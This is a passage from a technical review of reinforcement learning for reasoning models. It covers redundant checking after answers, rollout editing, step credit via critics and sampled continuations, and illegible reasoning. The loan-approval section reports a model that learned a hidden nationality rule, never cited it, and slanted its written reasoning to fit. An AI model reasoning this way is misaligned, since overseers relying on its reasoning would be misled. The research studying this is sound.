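Other measures show the opposite pattern. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, analysed 960 responses to AIME problems from Nemotron-4B. Among responses of similar length, the wrong ones recalculated numbers and contradicted themselves more often than the right ones. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, examined 6,023 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter imitation of R1. The wrong responses contained twice as many words such as "wait" and "however" as the right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*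 (2026) reports that wrong responses were also longer than right ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller relative of Wei and colleagues' model, was trained with GRPO.

Wei and colleagues' comparison within each prompt controls for problem difficulty better than the first two of these, which matters because hard problems could produce both more checking and more errors. But counting repeated answers is different from counting checks, and the starting point of the feedback loop depends on treating the two as interchangeable.

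### Checking grew before the answer too

Checking also rose before the answer, which suggests another explanation. A check before the answer can catch a mistake, so an outcome reward should reinforce it, and the habit may then carry over to the text after the answer.

A check that corrects a wrong candidate answer comes before answer emergence, and a check that confirms a right one comes after it. If the model checked candidate answers more often as training went on, both of Wei and colleagues' counts would therefore rise.

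*First Try Matters* (2025) measured how much reasoning models gain from the text they write after their first candidate answer. This text made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and mostly confirmed the candidate, but it raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. An outcome reward can reinforce a habit of checking with a benefit of that size, even if most individual checks change nothing.

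Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of spill-over in *Anti-Length Shift*. They collected prompts for which every sampled response was correct at the start of GRPO training. When every response in a group is correct, each has zero advantage, so these prompts gave no training signal for longer responses. The model's responses to them still grew longer during training, as did its responses to test prompts, which were not used in training.

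Wu and colleagues also counted words that signal hesitation or checking. These words became more common on both easy and hard test problems, and increased more on the hard ones. The researchers suggest that the model learned to use them on hard problems, where reflection helps, and then used them on easy problems too.

Their experiment shows that checking can grow on a problem without any credit from that problem, but it doesn't show which updates elsewhere were responsible. Useful checks on hard problems are a plausible source, but needless checks in successful answers to those problems could also have contributed. Separating the two requires marking where the answer appears, as Wei and colleagues did, but Wu and colleagues counted words over whole responses. Training the same model to imitate worked examples also lengthened its responses to the easy prompts, so this kind of growth doesn't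 require an outcome reward.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report similar growth in a trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero*, and call it length inertia. They tracked problems that the model solved perfectly at its first attempt in each batch, and found that its responses to them became longer. However, harder problems enter this group as the model improves, and those problems may need longer answers. Wu and colleagues avoided this shift by following a fixed set of prompts.

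Wei and colleagues' count of checking words after the answer may be affected in the same way, since it covers only rollouts that contain a correct answer. As accuracy rose, more of those rollouts probably came from hard problems, where the model may check more at every stage. The count also depends on when the parser can recognise an answer. If training taught the model to state a clear answer sooner, text that used to fall before answer emergence would now fall after it.

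Word counts can also exaggerate a change in behaviour. Ding and colleagues took 100 responses that did not contain the word "wait" and inserted it once. The probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. If one check tends to lead to more, a small increase in the chance of a first check can produce a large increase in the number of checking words.

### Editing successful rollouts

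Wei and colleagues designed a remedy, dynamic rollout editing, that gives the model examples of stopping after a correct answer. For each prompt, the model writes four responses, and the training program tries to make an edited version of each one:

1. The program finds the first sentence at which the correct answer emerges.
2. Because this sentence may be in the middle of a calculation, the program adds the words "Final Answer" and lets the model continue. If the model gives the same answer and closes its thinking, the program accepts this as the place to cut. Otherwise it tries the next sentence.
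3. The program deletes the original thinking after the cut, and the model writes a new final response. If that response does not give the correct answer, the program discards the edit and uses a copy of the original instead.
4. An accepted edit scores 1, a correct original scores 0, and a wrong response scores −1. GRPO turns these scores into advantages within the group of eight.

The edit and its original share all the text up to the cut. The original often gets a negative advantage, which would also discourage the reasoning that found the answer. Prefix masking prevents this by leaving the shared text out of the original's loss. When the researchers removed the masking, thinking before the answer shrank more than in any other version they tested, and accuracy later fell.

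They also modified clipping to keep a gradient beyond the usual limit. The model was unlikely to write the edited ending at that point, so ordinary clipping would soon stop the model from learning it.

Two groups illustrate the scoring. In the first, all four originals are correct and have accepted edits. In the second, two originals are correct and have accepted edits, while the other two never reach the answer and the program copies them unchanged.

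| Response | Score | Advantage with four correct originals | Advantage with two correct originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted edit | 1 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Correct original | 0 | −1 | +0.30 |
| Wrong original or its copy | −1 | – | −0.90 |

With two correct originals, the checks after the answer still get positive credit, but much less than the edit that stops, and with four they get negative credit. Plain GRPO would give all four an advantage of zero, so the method creates a preference for stopping from problems that would otherwise have no effect on training.

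A model trained with plain GRPO also learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, found that for more than half of the problems in each of two popular training sets, a model's eight answers were all right or all wrong. In Wei and colleagues' training, the program accepted edits for 87.2% of sampled responses, so most groups probably contained several examples of stopping.

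Some accepted edits come from originals that reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Training the model to prefer those edits teaches it to keep a correct answer as well as to write less, so any gain in accuracy could come partly from keeping correct answers.

### Models that could already reason

Wei and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen3 models that already wrote long reasoning. They trained the models on mathematics problems and tested them on three years of AIME, GPQA's science questions and a set of programming problems. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens and average accuracy across the five tests.

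| Training | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,407 tokens, 71.8% | 13,609 tokens, 63.6% | 14,572 tokens, 80.8% |
| GRPO | 16,739 tokens, 71.5% | 13,365 tokens, 63.2% | 13,238 tokens, 78.7% |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 17,051 tokens, 70.5% | 13,030 tokens, 62.6% | 13,710 tokens, 79.1% |
| Dynamic rollout editing | 12,545 tokens, 72.3% | 10,572 tokens, 63.9% | 10,979 tokens, 79.8% |

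Editing cut thinking by 22% to 28% compared with the untrained models. Accuracy was slightly higher for the two smaller models and one point lower for the largest. On a selection of AIME problems, most of the reduction came after the answer. On programming, the models used 8% to 17% fewer tokens.

The size of the reduction depends partly on when the researchers stopped training. For editing, they chose the first version of the model whose average thinking on a validation set was shorter than the untrained model's average thinking before it reached the answer. They trained the other methods for 100 steps, unless a run collapsed earlier. Choosing the edited model by length favours editing in the length comparison, though it did not select for accuracy.

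Plain GRPO shortened the thinking of all three models by about 2% to 9%. Yet the imbalance that is supposed to start the feedback loop was present in this setting too. In the originals that Wei and colleagues sampled while training with edits, successful responses again repeated their answers more often than failed ones. If that imbalance were enough to make GRPO amplify checking, the plain GRPO runs should have shown some sign of it.

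They are not a decisive test, however. A hundred steps may be too few for the loop to develop. Training also limited each response to 28,000 tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 20,000 thinking tokens on AIME problems, so some of its responses to hard problems probably reached the limit and failed. That would have favoured shorter responses and could have hidden a tendency to check more. The averages also cover all thinking, so text after the answer could have grown while earlier text shrank.

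Other laboratories have seen similar reductions. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, trained two small imitations of R1 with plain GRPO. Average response length fell from 7,591 tokens to 7,263 in one and from 9,048 to 7,864 in the other. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) reports that responses from three models mostly became shorter during reinforcement learning, and attributes this to redundant reflection in the models' initial responses. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), Qwen mathematics models dropped repetitive steps during training, while a Gemma model that began with very short answers came to write longer ones.

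The starting model therefore seems to matter a great deal. A base model that rarely checks can learn a useful habit of checking and then overuse it, while more checking may add little for a model that already checks constantly.

Even when responses grow longer overall, the correct ones may not. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tracked correct and incorrect responses separately during GRPO training of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Incorrect responses became longer, but correct ones stayed about the same length. If filler had been spreading mainly by accompanying correct answers, the correct responses should have grown.

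The form of the loss also matters, though experiments disagree about how. Tang and colleagues found that responses grew when the loss added up all tokens equally, and stayed flat when it divided each response's loss by its length. The comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggested the opposite. Wei and colleagues' loss includes the division, so the effect Tang and colleagues observed cannot explain the growth in checking in the Qwen3-4B-Base run.

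### Separating credit from a preference for stopping

The success of editing is good evidence that much of the deleted text was unnecessary, but weak evidence about where that text came from. The three Qwen3 reasoning models wrote long checks before Wei and colleagues began training them, and plain GRPO did not lengthen their responses. A preference for stopping can remove needless checks whether the model learned them from imitation, from useful checks elsewhere or from credit for correct answers.

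Wei and colleagues point out that a general length penalty worked much less well than editing, and suggest that editing succeeds because it targets the text after the answer. It may matter just as much that editing adds responses that stop right after the answer to almost every group. A length penalty can only compare responses the model has written, and a model that nearly always checks will rarely write one that stops there. Ding and colleagues make the same point about plain GRPO. In their method, some sampled responses come from a version of the model that cannot use words such as "wait".

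Identifying the cause requires a run that removes the credit for text after the answer without rewarding the model for stopping. Tan and colleagues' DEPO method nearly does this. It finds the first correct answer in a successful response and reduces the advantage of the thinking after it by up to half, depending on how many redundant steps that thinking contains. Without its separate length penalty, DEPO averaged 5,174 tokens on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 7,263 for plain GRPO. Accuracy was 70.3% with DEPO and 71.3% with GRPO.

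This may not show that credit for later text had been sustaining the checking, because DEPO itself creates a preference for stopping at the answer. It reduces the advantage of responses that continue past the answer, while those that stop there keep their full advantage. Suppose a model checks again with probability 0.7 and its answer is certain to be right. Four redundant steps reduce the advantage to 0.57 of its original value. The average push on checking is then 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.57 − 0.3 × 0.7 × 1, or about −0.09 times the step size. Under plain GRPO it would be zero. DEPO also encourages brevity by giving responses that exceed the length limit a reward of −1, lower than the 0 for a wrong answer.

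Other methods that reduce credit after the answer change even more things at once. LC-R1, from *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), cuts the reasoning at the first correct answer and also explicitly rewards brevity. Lee and colleagues' method gives less credit each time a response confirms the same correct answer, and penalises text that leads to a wrong one. They describe its correct responses as longer than GRPO's but more productive, so reducing the credit for repeated confirmation doesn't always shorten reasoning.

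A better control would repeat the original Qwen3-4B-Base run with the same rewards and no edits, but exclude all thinking after the first correct answer from the loss. It would also have to exclude the token that ends the thinking, or successful responses that stopped would still make stopping more likely. The same exclusions would have to apply to failed responses, because those that reached the right answer and then lost it would otherwise discourage continuing. The choice between checking and stopping after a correct answer could then change only through updates from other tokens.

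Researchers could train several models each way and test them on the same saved prefixes, each ending just after a correct answer. If checking increased equally under both kinds of training, spill-over would explain the growth. If it increased only under plain GRPO, the growth would require credit for text after the answer. Researchers would still need to test whether those checks were filler, by comparing how often the model kept its correct answer when it checked and when it was made to stop.

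## A loan-approval experiment in which the reasoning could be deleted

Making a model answer early shows whether it needs the rest of its text. The result is easiest to interpret when the task requires no reasoning. In *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), Arditi and colleagues trained a model on such a task: approving or rejecting loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as "approve every Canadian". The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision, and a single reward reinforced both the reasoning and the decision.

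In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Caleb Biddulph (2025) used this experiment to argue that much of what reasoning models write is vestigial, meaning that it is left over from an earlier stage and no longer does anything for the trained model.

Each application was a short invented description of an applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, with a request for $5,000. Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of eight. The reward was up to 2 points for a correct decision and up to 1 more for a valid answer in the required format. It did not depend on length.

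The model learned the nationality rule within about 150 training steps and then followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training. They appeared mostly in a recap of the application.

However, the model's reasoning did change with the applicant's nationality. The researchers compared otherwise identical applications from a Canadian and an American who each spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The reasoning described the deficit as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

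### A sensible rule and a strange one

Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income (income minus expenses). The model learned nearly all of them. Another language model judged whether each response used the deciding attribute to justify its decision. Training only modestly changed the rates at which responses did this, raising some and lowering others.

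Training usually made responses that used the attribute more common if they had tended to be correct before training, and rarer if they had tended to be wrong.

Biddulph explains this with two opposite rules, one approving applicants with a positive net income and the other approving those with a negative one. A model that considers net income will normally count a surplus in the applicant's favour. That leads to the right decision under the first, sensible rule but the wrong one under the second, strange rule, where the model does better if it ignores net income, plays it down or gives more weight to something else, such as a master's degree.

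After training on the strange rule, the model still discussed net income. It typically described a surplus as too small to support more debt and a deficit as too small to matter. The judge read one response at a time and could not compare them, so it counted both as using net income. A high rate of net income use therefore doesn't mean the model stated the rule it was following.

### Answering at once

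At Biddulph's request, Arditi tested whether the model trained on nationality still needed its reasoning. He started each response at the recommendation, so the model had to decide immediately.

| What the trained model did | Decisions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Wrote its reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Answered at once, with the original instructions | 73.6% |
| Answered at once, with instructions that did not ask for reasoning | 81.3% |

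On average, half of the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score about 50%. Without its reasoning, the model kept between 48% and 63% of its advantage over guessing. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributed the drop to the model never having been trained to answer immediately.

Another test in the original experiment complicates this conclusion. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, then changed the nationality in the application and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the written reasoning even when the application called for the opposite decision.

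When Arditi let the model add to the old reasoning before deciding, 75% of decisions stayed the same. When he deleted the second half of that reasoning and let the model continue from there, only about 37% stayed the same.

The results of the two tests are compatible because the model could often decide from the application alone, but usually took the decision from the reasoning when it was present. One reader suggested that the reasoning was a convenient record of a decision the model had already made, and that longer or more varied training would weaken the reasoning's influence. Arditi agreed that the text worked like such a record.

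### Why the text stayed

Biddulph's explanation is that training reinforces reasoning that correlates with reward, whether or not the reasoning causes the right answer. On average, though, training makes a sentence more likely only if the model earns more reward after writing it than after writing the alternatives.

The loan rules can meet this stricter condition because the reasoning comes before the decision and can affect it. Suppose that early in training the model cites the deciding attribute 10% of the time, and that citing it raises the accuracy of its decisions from 60% to 95%. The prefix value is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.635, and the average push toward citing the attribute is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.635), or about 0.03 times the step size.

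If the model learns to pick out the attribute directly from the application, and is right 99% of the time whether or not it cites the attribute, then training on average neither encourages nor discourages citing it. The model keeps citing the attribute about as often as it did when the advantage disappeared. Biddulph describes a race between these two ways of solving the task, with the final mix of reasoning depending on how quickly each develops. With nationality, the written method never started to develop because the model did not cite nationality as a reason in the first place.

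On this account, as on Biddulph's, nothing necessarily removes the text once the answer no longer depends on it. GRPO also has few reward differences to learn from by then, because when each response has a 99.5% chance of being correct, about 96% of groups of eight are entirely correct.

The loan model had not reached that neutral point, because with the original instructions it did much worse without its reasoning. If it skipped the reasoning in 1% of responses, the average update to its tendency to skip would be about 0.01 × (0.736 − 0.992), or −0.0026 times the step size, so training would still slightly favour writing the reasoning. The format reward probably favoured it too, since it was given for including a reasoning section.

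A model can therefore keep generating text that its task doesn't require. It answers poorly without the text because it has had no training in answering that way, and it gets none because such answers lower its reward.

### When unused text shrinks

A commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive an aggressive length penalty, at least on familiar problems where the model is rewarded for outcomes. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably remove it, and expected the loan model to end up writing no reasoning. But Biddulph also thought the leftover text was somewhat useful as a record of what the model had once considered, much as fossils are useful to biologists.

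Reasoning sometimes gets shorter during training even without a length penalty. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, trained several models on school mathematics, common-sense questions and programming, with rewards for correct final answers. Reasoning lengthened as accuracy improved, then shortened after accuracy levelled off. The trained models did about as well with their reasoning turned off. Length normalisation, which favours short correct responses, is one possible explanation for the shortening, but the experiment did not isolate a cause.

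Length normalisation cannot explain every case. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a run in which the model wrote less and less reasoning under Dr. GRPO, which omits length normalisation. The model was only 37.5% accurate after earlier training on written reasoning, so the reasoning may have been lowering its accuracy. If so, an outcome reward would favour less reasoning.

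Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, compared tasks more systematically by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. To measure how much the model relied on its reasoning, they cut off each response after every token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. A score near zero means the answer was about as likely before the model wrote anything as after the full reasoning.

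Reliance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The researchers also trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where reliance ended low and another model could not recover the answer from the reasoning, these models were about as accurate as those trained with reasoning, with an average difference of about 5 percentage points. On the remaining tasks, the models trained with reasoning were about 18 points more accurate.

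The direct-answer models were trained without reasoning, so their results are better evidence than the loan test that some reasoning is unnecessary. In one extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

On the hardest MATH problems, by contrast, the model's accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, and its reliance score rose from 0.23 to 0.51.

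This difference has a general cause. A model's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can compute before producing a token. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that on tasks exceeding this limit, no model can keep its full accuracy if its reasoning is replaced by text that does not depend on it. Erasing the reasoning of open models lowered their accuracy on MATH500 and AIME by 52 to 82 percentage points. Models trained with GRPO showed the same pattern, even when the reward was random.

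A large drop doesn't mean that every sentence was necessary, since erasing everything also removes any answer the model has already written. Biddulph suggested that a model might be able to do five steps of a 20-step proof at once and still write out all 20. Some of that text would be vestigial even though the model couldn't have done the whole proof without writing.

### Nonsense that may be in use

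Text that looks useless can still affect a model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent final response. Cutting the reasoning where it became illegible and asking for an immediate answer lowered accuracy by 53%.

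The cut removed everything after that point, as a reader of Jose's post objected. Suppose a response works out 12 × 3 = 36, lapses into nonsense, then adds 4 to get 40. Cutting at the nonsense also removes the addition, so the answer may be wrong even if the nonsense contributed nothing. Jose got similar results when grading the text in sections of 500 characters instead of 5,000, but placing the cut more precisely still removes any useful steps that come after it.

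Jose also sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found little overall relationship between legibility and success. More legible responses did better on some questions and worse on others. This is evidence against illegible text being an especially effective way to reason. The model could still be using the text, because illegible reasoning that worked as well as ordinary reasoning would give the same result.

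Some of the nonsense may not have come from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the R1 experiment with a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The share of questions R1 answered correctly rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where its original reasoning had been most garbled, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%.

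These results suggest that the first company had set up the model badly. Jose accepted that faulty setups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thought the cutting test suggested that models made some use of illegible text, though he pointed out that such text could help a model less than legible reasoning would have.

Other work in 2026 has not settled the matter. Another commenter on Jose's post gave QwQ complete samples of its own reasoning and measured the accuracy of its answers. Accuracy was higher when the samples were less legible, but the effect disappeared after accounting for length. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) presents a theorem that, in its setting, preventing a model's language from changing during reinforcement learning lowers the expected reward. The result suggests that some unusual language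 is useful, but it does not identify which words matter.

A better test would remove only the nonsense and then train the model on the edited responses, so that it adapts to the change. Jose's critic expected accuracy to fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for the least legible models, but had not run the test. Biddulph proposed replacing the nonsense with dots, in case the model uses the extra tokens for computation regardless of their content.

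Writing dots before answering can help a model answer correctly. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2.5 had to solve systems of equations without reasoning in words. It solved 28.7% when it answered immediately, 39.2% when it first wrote 25 dots, and 45.8% when it first wrote 25 counting tokens. Researchers call these filler tokens, but tokens that raise the chance of a correct answer are not filler in the sense used here. An outcome reward can reinforce them because they help. The benefit is far from universal. *Think Fast* (2026) tested several frontier models on a range of benchmarks and found practically no overall effect from adding such tokens.

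## Critics and sampled continuations as judges of each step

A row of dots that helps a model can look as useless to a reader as a repeated check that does nothing, but only the dots raise the prefix value. A trainer who knew this value at every point could credit each step with the change it caused, so useless filler would get no credit.

### A response with four prefix values

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. In the first step of one response, it finds a substitution that raises its chance of success to 80%. It restates its plan in the second step and checks the substitution in the third, and neither step changes that chance. In the fourth step, it does the remaining arithmetic and gives the answer. The prefix values at the start of the four steps are 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8.

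Kazemnejad and colleagues credit each step with the difference in value:

step credit = reward received in the step + value after the step − value before the step

With an outcome reward, the first term is zero until the last step, and the value after the response ends is zero because no more reward can follow. This is the critic-based advantage at λ = 0, applied to whole steps instead of tokens.

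The table compares this rule with GRPO and with a perfect critic at λ = 1. The GRPO figures assume a group of ten rollouts, three of them correct. In each cell, the first number applies if the final answer is right and the second if it is wrong.

| Step | Prefix value | GRPO | Perfect critic, λ = 1 | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the substitution | 0.3 → 0.8 | +1.53 / −0.65 | +0.7 / −0.3 | +0.5 / +0.5 |
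| Restates the plan | 0.8 → 0.8 | +1.53 / −0.65 | +0.2 / −0.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Checks the substitution | 0.8 → 0.8 | +1.53 / −0.65 | +0.2 / −0.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Calculates and answers | 0.8 → end | +1.53 / −0.65 | +0.2 / −0.8 | +0.2 / −0.8 |

The restatement gets no credit from value differences, whether the response succeeds or fails. With λ = 1, its credit is +0.2 in 80% of cases and −0.8 in the other 20%, which averages zero. Under GRPO, its credit averages 0.8 × 1.53 − 0.2 × 0.65, or about +1.09. Skipping the restatement would get the same average credit, so the two effects cancel, but only over many rollouts.

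Value differences also assign more sensible credit to the substitution, the step that introduced the right method. If the model makes an arithmetic slip in the last line, value differences still give that step +0.5, while GRPO and the λ = 1 critic both penalize it.

### Zero credit is not a penalty

Suppose the model restates its plan 70% of the time at this point and otherwise goes straight to the arithmetic. Both options leave the prefix value at 0.8, so both get zero credit and training does not change the 70% rate.

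Accurate value differences would therefore keep the rate of filler from drifting up or down because of an uneven run of samples. Length normalisation and clipping could not change the rate either, since dividing or limiting an update of zero still gives zero. But filler that the model had already learned would remain. Removing it requires something that makes the longer response score worse, such as a length penalty.

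Accurate values would not stop every kind of growth either. Useful checks would still earn positive credit, and that reinforcement could spill over to useless checks and make them more common. Reinforcing good starts would also still make the checks that usually follow them more common.

### When the critic is wrong

A real critic makes errors, and when credit is based on value differences, filler gets credit only because of those errors. If the critic predicts 0.80 before a restatement and 0.85 after it, the restatement gets +0.05 whether or not the final answer is correct. At λ = 1, an error does less harm because the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline and cannot change the average update.

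At λ = 0, a critic's errors can reinforce filler on average if they always go in the same direction. In the earlier example of sound and faulty starts, rollouts with a check succeeded 74% of the time and those without one succeeded 26% of the time, although the checks had no effect on success.

Now suppose a critic's prediction depends on whether the response contains a check, but not on whether its start was sound. Fitted to these rollouts, the critic would predict 0.5 before the choice, 0.74 after a check and 0.26 after skipping it. Checking would get an advantage of +0.24 and skipping it −0.24. After a sound start, where the model checks 80% of the time, the average push towards checking would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.48, or about 0.08, times the step size.

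In the same situation, GRPO on average neither raises nor lowers the probability of filler. So a method designed to assign credit more precisely can reinforce filler because it accompanies correct answers, an effect people often attribute to GRPO. Whether it does depends on how well critics judge individual steps.

### Testing a critic against sampled values

In October 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues published a direct test of a critic. They took responses to MATH problems from DeepSeekMath 7B, which they were training with PPO. They sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step and used the share that reached the correct answer as the step's true value. The sampling error in this estimate is at most about 0.03, so the estimate is a good standard for judging a critic.

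The critic often gave high values to prefixes from which the model nearly always failed, and low values to prefixes from which it nearly always succeeded. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value began low and rose to about 65% over training.

Comparing steps was even harder for the critic. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest true value. For most of the training run, it did little better than the one-in-five rate expected by chance.

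The critics in these experiments had seemed well trained by a standard check, with predictions that explained 70% to 90% of the variation in final rewards. The two results are compatible because a critic can explain most of that variation by recognising how hard each problem is. Step credit depends on much smaller differences within one response.

The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble text from the critic's training, while later ones vary more. Late errors make it harder to withhold credit from filler, because needless checks after the answer come late in a response.

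### Sampling the value instead

Their alternative, VinePPO, does not use a critic. At the start of each reasoning step, the current model writes nine continuations, and the share that succeed becomes the estimated value. Every token in the step then gets the difference between the estimates at the step's start and end. The training program discards the continuations after scoring them.

These estimates are right on average however few continuations the model writes, so they are not consistently biased towards checks, as a critic's estimates might be. But they are noisy. If the true value is 0.8, the standard deviation is about 0.13 for an estimate from nine continuations and about 0.19 for the difference between two independent estimates. The restatement in the four-value example would therefore usually get a small positive or negative credit instead of exactly zero. With a perfect critic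 at λ = 1, the standard deviation of that credit would be 0.4, about twice as large.

The noise disappears once success is certain. After the model writes the root of x² = 9, all nine continuations succeed whether they are sampled before or after a second check, so the check gets exactly zero credit every time.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods compared, on both MATH and school word problems and with both models tested. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about two thirds of PPO's training time with the larger model and about one third with the smaller.

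This was good evidence that the critic had limited PPO's performance. But VinePPO changes the credit given to decisive steps as well as to filler, so the result does not show that credit for filler was the reason. A method that stopped penalising a good substitution because of a later mistake could improve accuracy even if it treated filler as before.

### Getting the direction right

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested a critic on the less demanding task of telling whether a stretch of reasoning raised or lowered the chance of success. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and took eight responses to each of 64 problems at five points during training. To estimate the prefix value, they sampled 128 continuations from each of nine places in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length.

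The critic predicted the right direction 50.34% of the time at the first of the five points and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing. In one response, the model correctly wrote sin² x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 99 percentage points after that claim, but the critic predicted a rise of nearly 4.

The percentages exclude stretches whose measured value did not change, since a change of zero has no direction. These stretches made up 32.5% of the total at the first point and 51.4% at the last. They are the most likely to be filler, though some are parts of hopeless attempts whose value stays at zero throughout. A critic could raise its prediction across all of them, reinforcing them at λ = 0, without affecting its score on this test.

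Wang and colleagues' remedy starts from Bayes' rule. Writing odds for the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, they show that

odds after a token = odds before it × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

The two probabilities are how often the model writes the token at that point in rollouts that eventually succeed and in rollouts that eventually fail. In the four-value example, the substitution raises the odds of success from 3/7 to 4, so it must be about 9.3 times as common in the successful rollouts as in the failed ones. For filler the ratio is exactly 1, so once the prefix is known, a filler token gives no information about whether the response will succeed.

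Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Wang and colleagues built a critic that produces one number per token, adds these numbers up along the response and converts the total into a probability. It learns from final outcomes alone and needs no extra sampling. (*OPPO* (2026) also uses a Bayesian update, but calculates the prefix values directly from a ratio for each token and does without a learned critic.)

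When the researchers trained different critics on the same fixed model, the new design predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. For changes large enough to distinguish from sampling noise, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. The improvement was small, but the models trained with the new critic did much better on mathematics.

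| Model | GRPO | PPO | PPO with the new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.0% | 16.3% | 19.9% |

A baseline that is more accurate overall could produce much of the gain by reducing noise. The main experiments used λ = 1, so the critic acted only as a baseline. Its predictions were closer to the sampled values at every position in a response, and the updates to the model were smaller and steadier. Better judgement of individual steps probably does not explain the whole gain, because the critic still got the direction wrong almost half the time. Its errors grew towards the end of a response, as did those of the critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues studied.

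Ordinary PPO, whose critic could not distinguish progress from setbacks, scored within about a point of GRPO on both Qwen models. In practice, PPO may therefore protect less against accidental credit for filler than its formula suggests. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes PPO's credit as fine-grained but noisy, and proposes a stronger critic as the remedy. It attributes the popularity of methods without critics to how difficult and expensive it is to train an accurate one.

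### Counting the cost of the continuations

Sampling avoids the critic's errors but takes a lot of computing. Singh and colleagues tested whether step credit is worth that computing as part of 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models, reported in November 2026. They preregistered each study, writing down its hypotheses and main comparisons before running it. Many of the runs tested ways of choosing training problems. The experiments on step credit used the four Qwen models and mathematics problems.

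Their main method divides each response into six segments by cutting it at five fixed positions, then samples four continuations from each cut. Continuations from later cuts are shorter because less of the response remains. If every response runs to the length limit, the 20 continuations together are about ten times as long as the original response and make up ten elevenths of all the text, or 91%, which is the share that the researchers measured.

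For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12.25 million generated tokens were enough for 584 updates with plain GRPO or 50 with step credit. The model trained with step credit was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points less accurate after the same number of tokens.

Comparing by token count exaggerates step credit's disadvantage, because the program only generates and scores the continuations, which takes less time per token than training on them. At equal training time, step credit was 7.8 points behind. The researchers also repeated the experiment with new random seeds and fewer continuations.

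| Continuations per cut | Share of generated tokens | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The figures are differences from GRPO in percentage points. More continuations gave no clear benefit per update, so noise in the estimated values was not limiting the method. With four continuations, this noise accounted for only about 4% of the average squared size of an update.

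At equal tokens, step credit was also 8 to 10 points behind on the three Qwen3 models. The table's equal-time comparisons stop early, when the step-credit runs have used up their tokens. In a further study with longer responses, Singh and colleagues let every method train for as long as GRPO took to use up its budget. The version with four continuations was still 3.3 points behind. A version modelled on VinePPO and a version with one continuation per cut were each 1.1 points behind, though the second difference could have been due to chance.

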